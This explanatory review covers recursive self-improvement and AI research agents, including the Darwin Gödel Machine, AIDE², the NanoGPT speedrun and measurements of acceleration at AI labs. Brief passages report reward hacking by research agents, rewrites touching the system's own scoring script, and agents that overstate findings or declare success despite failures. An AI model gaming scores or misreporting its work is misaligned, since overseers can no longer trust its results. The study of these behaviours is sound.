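The second row is the most relevant to rewriting. With a rewriter that never changed, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, and letting the rewriter change added 11 more. Always picking the best scorer as parent reduced the gain almost as much as freezing the rewriter did, and removing the archive reduced it far more. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, which means that much of the system's success came from parts the agents could not edit.

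A more direct sign of better rewriting is that 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. But the two runs modified different agents, so the later rewriters may simply have had code that was harder to break. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system, which averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so repeating the controls would be slow.

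The new harnesses also helped models other than the one they were developed with, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent from the Polyglot run gained only a little over one point with either of two other models. A laboratory that replaces its model every few months could lose some of the gains from its harness each time.

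### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that codes better also rewrites itself better. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring how well the scores that guide the search predict the success of an agent's descendants. They did this for two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as the first coding agent to edit its own full codebase. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. Some strong coders had disappointing descendants, while some mediocre coders had successful ones.

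The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by its clade, the biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

rating = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade.

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 and 7, while agent B solves 9 and its children solve 12 and 13. A has the better score of its own, but when each agent is counted together with its children, as a clade, A has 27 out of 60 (45%) and B has 34 out of 60 (57%). The system is therefore more likely to choose B as a parent. Clade ratings had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with descendants' success on the two benchmarks. They are also less noisy than a single agent's score because they use more test results.

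Wang and colleagues made testing more flexible too. The earlier systems tested every new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it failed the first several. After each task, their system either tests an agent further or creates a new one.

On SWE-bench the best agent reached 56.7%, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier systems, and it used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Wang and colleagues also prove that a perfect clade rating would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices. The proof assumes, among other things, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that tests are repeatable, so it motivates the method more than it guarantees that the method will work.

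The agents' designers found this better way of choosing parents by rewriting a part of the loop that the agents still cannot edit. By contrast, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Dream-RSI improves its exploration policy by replaying past discoveries and leaves the coding agent unchanged.

### Making the rewriter editable

Hyperagents can rewrite their own meta agent and are meant for tasks that require different skills from those needed to rewrite an agent. The first meta agent was deliberately crude, and its only instruction was to modify any part of the codebase. The system could change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the model, but not the model itself, the tests, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen.

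Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first ran the system on two tasks together: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The meta agents built themselves a log of past scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one case the system detected that it was accepting 99% of papers, which gave an accuracy of 49%. It corrected this and reached 63%.

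To find out whether the meta agents had become better rewriters in general, they moved them to a third job, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Their measure was improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M gets a starting task agent A and k rounds in which to produce better ones, while M itself stays fixed. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of A.

The best agent is the one that does best on separate validation tasks. The results below are for k = 50, with five runs of each version.

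| Transferred from the earlier jobs | Lowest imp@50 | Median imp@50 | Highest imp@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Both agents | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows make a good swap test. Both start from the same task agent and allow the same number of rounds, and they differ only in the rewriter. The worst run in the third row beat the best run in the first by a wide margin. So these meta agents had become better at rewriting, and on a kind of task they had never seen. (The match is in rounds, not computation, because a rewritten agent may call the model more often within a round.)

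The transferred meta agents may have learned something quite modest, though. The starting task agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because the model could not grade. There are four possible grades, so random guesses in the right format would score about 25%. The paper-review job had started from zero for the same reason, so the transferred meta agents came from runs that had already overcome a formatting fault. A fairer test would start both meta agents from a task agent that already answers in the right format.

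Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started one run from a working, human-written grader, paired with a transferred meta agent that could keep editing itself. After 200 rounds, the test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700 and accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The test-score gain of 0.030 is an improvement on a good human design, but it is much smaller than 0.630.

The head start also faded. When the initial system could edit its own meta agent for 200 rounds, it reached 0.610 on math grading. A system that began with the transferred agents reached 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that gains get harder to make near the top of the scale. The better rewriter reached a good score sooner but did not end up clearly higher, and improvement in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

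Hyperagents did about as well as rewriters that people had carefully built. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions to the two original jobs, it scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. Hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372, but neither difference was significant. In another experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. They repeatedly reinvented a textbook method that balances high scores against untried options. Average performance over both jobs was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human rule. These differences were not significant either, so the agents may have matched the human rule, but there is no sign that they beat it.

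### A research agent with hidden grades

Graders and robot rewards are some way from AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI came closer in September 2026 with AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise, such as a program that trains a model and that model's accuracy. The agent repeatedly edits the code, runs it and checks the score until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars, then submits one version.

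In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code of the best research agent so far and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent works through a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering. Its grade is

g = average score of its solutions on private data,

and the outer loop keeps the rewrite only if g beats the best grade so far. The research agent never sees the private data. This precaution mattered. Among the rewrites that received a grade and failed, about a quarter had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

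The main run took eight days. The loop accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

Seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen and colleagues calculate that noise alone would make a loop accept about four of 99 useless changes. Two other complete runs of AIDE² accepted two and four changes. The outer loop can still keep a rewrite that scored well by chance, even though hidden grading stops the research agent from fitting its solutions to the private data.

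Tests not used in the selection are therefore more convincing. AIDE₀ is the starting agent, and AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85.

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest optimization | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
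| WeatherBench 2: improving a weather model | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ both clearly beat AIDE₀ on every test. AIDE₈₅ is well ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, slightly ahead on MLE-Bench and about even on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because the selection tasks included nothing like it, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent, and the human-built agent's results varied widely. AIDE₈₅ is not consistently better than AIDE₄₇, so most of the transferable progress came in the first half of the run.

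The starting agent, which Weco had stripped down from an older product, left obvious room for improvement. It always built on its best attempt, and it put its whole history into each prompt, which sometimes exceeded the model's limit and ended the run. AIDE₈₅ rotates among five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and reads a short summary instead of the full history. Its prompts were about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which left more money for more attempts.

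A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, AIDE₈₅ scored 1858 with the cheap Gemini 3 Flash, while AIDE₀ scored 1796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. But on MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's scores.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They had the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, then put those programs into real training runs. They counted a case as hacking if the program crashed in training or kept less than half of its measured speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the number counted as hacking fell from 21 for AIDE₀ to 12 for AIDE₈₅.

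Nobody selected for this, and it is unclear which rewrites caused it. One likely candidate is a standing reminder in AIDE₈₅'s prompts that hidden data will decide the score. Another safeguard, a rule against picking lucky high scores, never changed a choice. AIDE₈₅ also fixes a scoring script that failed every test case in a task whenever one crashed. This repair is a welcome contrast to H59, which exploited EURISKO's scoring, but it also means that the rewrites could affect how the system measured them.

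### The ignition test

The human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made all the rewrites in the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the next agent for it to edit, but never did any editing itself. AIDE₈₅ is better than AIDE₀ at improving machine-learning code, since it gets better results on the same tasks for the same money, but the agent that improved the research agents did not change over the eight days.

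Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent each ran the outer loop. Each had three runs of 50 steps, and every run started by rewriting AIDE₄₇. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The runs led by AIDE₄₇ got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, while those led by the human-built agent took about 40, which could mean that AIDE₄₇ rewrites faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

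AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse at the job than an agent built on two years of human work, even though the loop had selected it for other tasks. It also did not lead to rapid improvement. MetaRSI reported a positive result from the same kind of comparison, so such tests need not end in a draw.

A decisive test would need many more runs. With three runs on each side, a standard statistical test can reliably detect only a difference of at least about three times the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17 runs on each side, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 64. At the pace of the main run, 50 steps take about four days, and grading every new agent on every task uses most of the resources.

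The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of runs. The human-built agent is the right baseline for deciding whether to promote AIDE₄₇. But testing whether the loop's own rewrites made the agent better at rewriting would also require running AIDE₀ in the outer loop, with the same language model and total budget. AIDE₄₇ could match the human-built agent whether it had improved greatly over AIDE₀ or not at all.

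The final agents would also need to be graded on tasks outside the loop, as Srikanth and colleagues say, because each side keeps its highest-scoring rewrites, and some of those score high by luck. Starting each side from several different research agents would show whether an advantage depends on the starting code, since AIDE₄₇ was given its own code to rewrite.

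## Whether AI agents can do the research that improves AI

A better harness gets more out of an existing model, but building better models requires research into how to train them. Some of that research is tuning, such as changing the training code, timing the run and keeping whatever makes it faster. Research also involves inventing new methods, which means deciding what to try, what would count as success and when to give up. Agents are already useful for tuning, but the evidence that they can invent methods is much weaker.

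### Tuning against a clear score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is an example of automated tuning. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps a store of earlier versions and their scores. In each round, it puts some of the higher-scoring ones into a prompt, Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the scoring program tests every new version. AlphaEvolve adds the versions that score well to the store and draws on them for later prompts.

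*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. It also made one of the kernels used in training Gemini 23% faster (a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip). That kernel is only a small part of the work, so Gemini's total training time fell by about 1%. Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, but a 1% gain makes little difference unless many more like it can be found.

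Other agents have beaten good human work. The system TTT-Discover wrote a kernel for the protein program AlphaFold that was over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the system used much the same strategy as the best people but carried it out better. Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%. Most were adjustments to constants, and some only changed the random seed. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the agent was editing the training code of a much smaller model, not its own. That code was 630 lines long, and a leading laboratory's training code is orders of magnitude longer.

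Large speed-ups can come from ordinary changes. On AlgoTune, a benchmark for making programs faster, an agent made one program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard library. Cunningham and Shetty cite three more benchmarks on which agents found surface-level speed-ups but no new algorithms.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The public contest that produced Muon is called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 graphics processors until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins. They can change the architecture, the optimizer and the code. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half in early 2026. The contest is a good test for agents because skilled people have already found the obvious improvements and trying an idea takes only a minute or two.

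Muon cut the time by 21%, and a pattern of connections borrowed from a 2015 image network cut it by 8%. Other large gains came from adopting known techniques. The agents' first contributions were smaller. One saved about 1.2% by replacing Python loops with faster library calls, and another saved about 0.9% by merging two graphics processor operations.

In June 2026 a start-up called Recursive used an automated research system to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a gain of 2.8%. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports results on Karpathy's task, in which a small model trains for five minutes. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had already worked on the task together. Their best solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. Recursive's system also slightly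 outperformed them when it started from a plain transformer trained with AdamW. Recursive acknowledges that the system might not have rediscovered techniques independently, since the underlying models may already have known many of them.

These results don't show whether agents are a good use of money, so in July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs about $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a model's estimates of the work behind each record.

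METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. The apparent gains of the two oldest models disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, giving them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At METR's rate, people spending the full $10,000 would have achieved a speed-up of about 4%.

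These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The contest's maintainer thought that only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's was worth adopting. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, but rejected changes that fitted the exact target too closely, such as stopping as soon as the loss reached 3.28, and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs".

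A second version of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Codex and Claude Code worked on this version for two weeks in spring 2026. After about 10,000 training runs, their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

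By August the human record stood at 2,600 steps. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. They had no internet access, so they could not look up the human solutions. The table shows the best run for each of six models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
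| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

The figures are noisy. Two runs of the same model could differ by 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of three or more runs. Still, the differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance.

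Almost all the models had the same winning ideas, but the stronger models were better at experimenting. They reran experiments with borderline results before deciding, and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried combining changes that did harm separately but helped together. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one failed run, and Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. No model came up with a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether the contest leaves little room for new ideas or the models cannot produce them.

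### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer a simple explanation of how agents can beat the best human work and still fall well short of replacing people. Imagine a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. It soon strips those and stops, while a person goes on picking at every height. Let λ be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds improvements. The share still to be found is

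λ · exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H x_H).

Both people and agents reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second.

Suppose a training method has 100 possible improvements and people find 10% of the remaining ones each month. After a year, they get an agent that can find 30% of those still left, and it does so immediately.

| Improvements still to be found | People alone | People and agent |
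|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| Month 12, before the agent | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Month 12, after the agent | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| Month 18 | 15.0 | 10.5 |
| Month 24 | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The agent immediately does the equivalent of about 3.4 months of human work. After that, people find 47% of the remaining improvements every six months, as they would have without it. The project stays 3.4 months ahead of where it would have been without the agent, and running the same agent again adds nothing. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work on a well-optimized problem.

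The long-run rate stays the same only because the agent doesn't improve. If a new agent could reach 50% of improvements instead of 30%, there would be a second jump of about 3.2 months' progress. Jumps of that size every three months or so would roughly double the pace of progress. To sustain that pace, each new agent would have to reach nearly 30% of the improvements that the previous one couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the help that agents give to people and the new openings for agents that each human discovery creates. Both would make agents more valuable than their model implies.

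*Expenditure on Agents* (2026) argues that agents solve many problems cheaply and then quickly stop making progress, so their returns on spending fall off faster than people's do. METR's runs roughly fit this pattern. Fable 5's run in Prime Intellect's test kept making progress but slowed a great deal, saving 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so.

### Inventing a training method

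*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes InnovationEval, a test for invention that Epoch AI designed. The test starts from a recent paper that introduced a better way of training models. An agent that has never seen the paper has to find its own improvement, and its grade is the share of the human method's gain that it achieves. The first paper was about SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

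GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. Both overstated their findings in their write-ups. A laboratory with many agents therefore cannot rely on their reports to decide which results deserve an expensive larger trial.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data already included SDPO. They did better, as expected, but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that knowledge of a good idea is not enough to get its full benefit. Their scores are little evidence of whether models can invent such an idea themselves. This problem will recur, since each new generation of models is trained on more of the papers.

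The 15% doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. SDPO is a single method that Epoch AI chose after it had succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams looked for something similar and found nothing. Fable 5's 2% is particularly hard to interpret because, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Yet Fable 5 had easily beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on the NanoGPT speedrun. Either the limits affected one task much more than the other, or skill at tuning doesn't reliably predict skill at invention.

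### Answering an open research question

InnovationEval still gives the agent a number to raise. Much research has no such number, so Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade an agent's answers as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model and graphics processors for experiments.

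The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but had few complaints about the engineering. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without human help. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones the authors had started with.

The agents went wrong once those hypotheses ran into trouble. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". That agent had over 100 hours left when it stopped looking for a new approach, and neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

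Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the AI reviews, because a model that could reliably judge research could supply the reward for training better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything.

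A repeat of the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, went wrong in much the same way. The model did use a real dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it had begun to scale up any one idea. Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original harness after some trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none addressed the main problems. This attempt to have a model improve the system that does the research failed for the same reasons as the research itself.

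Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the answers. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team collected forecasts from twelve collaborators beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on them, but the agents did not. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither paper came close.

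*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) had reported similar failures with six agents that divided the stages of a research project among themselves. Three of the four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents fell back on whatever was common in their training data, drifted from the plan when it became hard to carry out, showed poor judgment in designing experiments, and declared success despite obvious failures.

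Their fourth attempt led to a paper that passed review at a venue that required an AI system as first author. One of three manuscripts by Sakana's AI Scientist also passed review at a conference workshop, and a paper from Intology's Zochi, which people helped prepare, was accepted to the main programme of a leading language conference. Kirgis and colleagues give such acceptances little weight. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

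### Why mathematics has gone better

In 2026 AI systems also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including the one about fluid flow. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 answered 88% of the questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier. It is strange that models this good at mathematics do so badly at improving a training method, which seems to demand less.

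Part of the explanation is that proofs are easy to check, so a system can make thousands of attempts and throw away the bad ones. Ideas in other fields are harder to check, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the agents did badly on InnovationEval even though it had a score to check their work against.

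Experiments also take more compute than steps in a proof. An agent can explore a mathematical argument just by thinking, but it usually has to train a model to find out whether a training idea works. Agents do best on the speedrun, where training takes little compute. More realistic work takes far more. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests from real model development, lists a pre-training task that needs 18,432 processor-hours for each agent's run, enough to train the speedrun's model about 100,000 times. Even then, a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. An agent that can run only a few trials has to choose them well and interpret noisy results correctly, which the weaker models in Prime Intellect's test could not do.

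Cost doesn't explain why the two papers were rejected, though, since those agents left most of their money unspent. They lacked the judgement to tell whether an experiment had settled anything and whether the answer was worth having. An open problem in mathematics requires much less of that judgement, because people have already decided that it matters and stated exactly what would count as a solution. The agents were given a question but had to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like.

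If so, progress may be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that models will rapidly get better at some kinds of optimization but not at others, and that the lagging kinds would slow the whole feedback loop.

The limits may also change quickly. In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty's note quoted the mathematician Terence Tao saying that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", but within months it had solved some of the hardest. In AI research, the sixteen agents on GPT-6 Astra had already gone beyond adjusting constants in October, when they designed a better form of linear attention, although they started from a recent human design and had a clear score.

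The newest evidence does not settle to what extent AI agents can do AI research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Those tasks cover more than AI research, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in late November, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

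## Whether the laboratories' own progress has sped up

Tests on set tasks show what agents can do, but not how much faster the laboratories using those agents are improving their models. The figures that laboratories have published mostly cover how much code the models write, how much more the staff think they get done, and how much compute the agents use. All of these could rise steeply without better models arriving any sooner if the extra work is worth little or if something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, holds research back.

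### Code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the four years before that.

Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their value. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have taken on. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had never thought the job worth four years of anyone's time, so the gain was presumably less than four years of work.

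Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much a researcher's total output would increase with eight times as much code. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, every standard economic model he considered puts the gain from coding agents above twofold. Others at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the quality and concision of the new code. For illustration, if output is the square root of the product of code and everything else a researcher does, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. That multiple falls to 2 if half the new lines are padding, and to 1.4 if three-quarters are.

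At Google DeepMind, too, AI writes most of the production code. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

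However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, using the term loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors, according to The News International. The two statements are compatible if AI did a lot of the work while the pace stayed the same. The chip industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep growing at a constant rate, and agents may likewise have helped Google DeepMind keep up a pace its staff could not have sustained alone. Kavukcuoglu may also have had in mind models finished after the October report. But if he meant to include Argon, the statements conflict, because the report explained Argon's score without mentioning AI's help.

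Either way, a laboratory can hand most of its coding to AI and see no change in its rate of progress.

### Experiments

Anthropic has weaker evidence about research than about engineering. Its best model chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude, but the comparison covered only moments when the researcher had taken a detour.

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The models can be compared fairly because they all had the same task, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speed-ups of real training.

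In a more open-ended project, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the level the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the large gain on the test was of much less benefit to Anthropic's actual work.

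When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it wrote that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the figure, assume that coding inference still takes a small share of spending compared with pay and experiments. They also take the rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. That seems reasonable, because OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments. But the rise is evidence of what OpenAI expects to gain from its agents, and only weak evidence of what it has gained so far.

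Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. This fits the "research intern" milestone that OpenAI says it reached by September. But a laboratory could reach that milestone without its models improving any faster.

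### What the staff think

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR's May 2026 survey asked technical workers one question about their speed over the same period and three about the value of what they produced. They reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since Anthropic's researchers had early access to a stronger model. The wording also matters, because someone who finishes a task four times as fast has not produced four times the value if AI mostly speeds up the less important tasks.

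METR calls surveys "flawed but useful". The main flaw is that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR was harsher about an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Controlled trials would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source developers slower. In the follow-up, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR said in February 2026 that losing them probably made the measured speed-up too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thought that developers were probably gaining more from AI than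 a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale.

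Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

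METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

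The pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, again driven by reasoning models. A new training method can therefore produce the same kind of acceleration as automated research. METR's baseline begins at about the time of that earlier acceleration, so the recent doubling comes on top of it, but the dates alone cannot show what caused the recent doubling.

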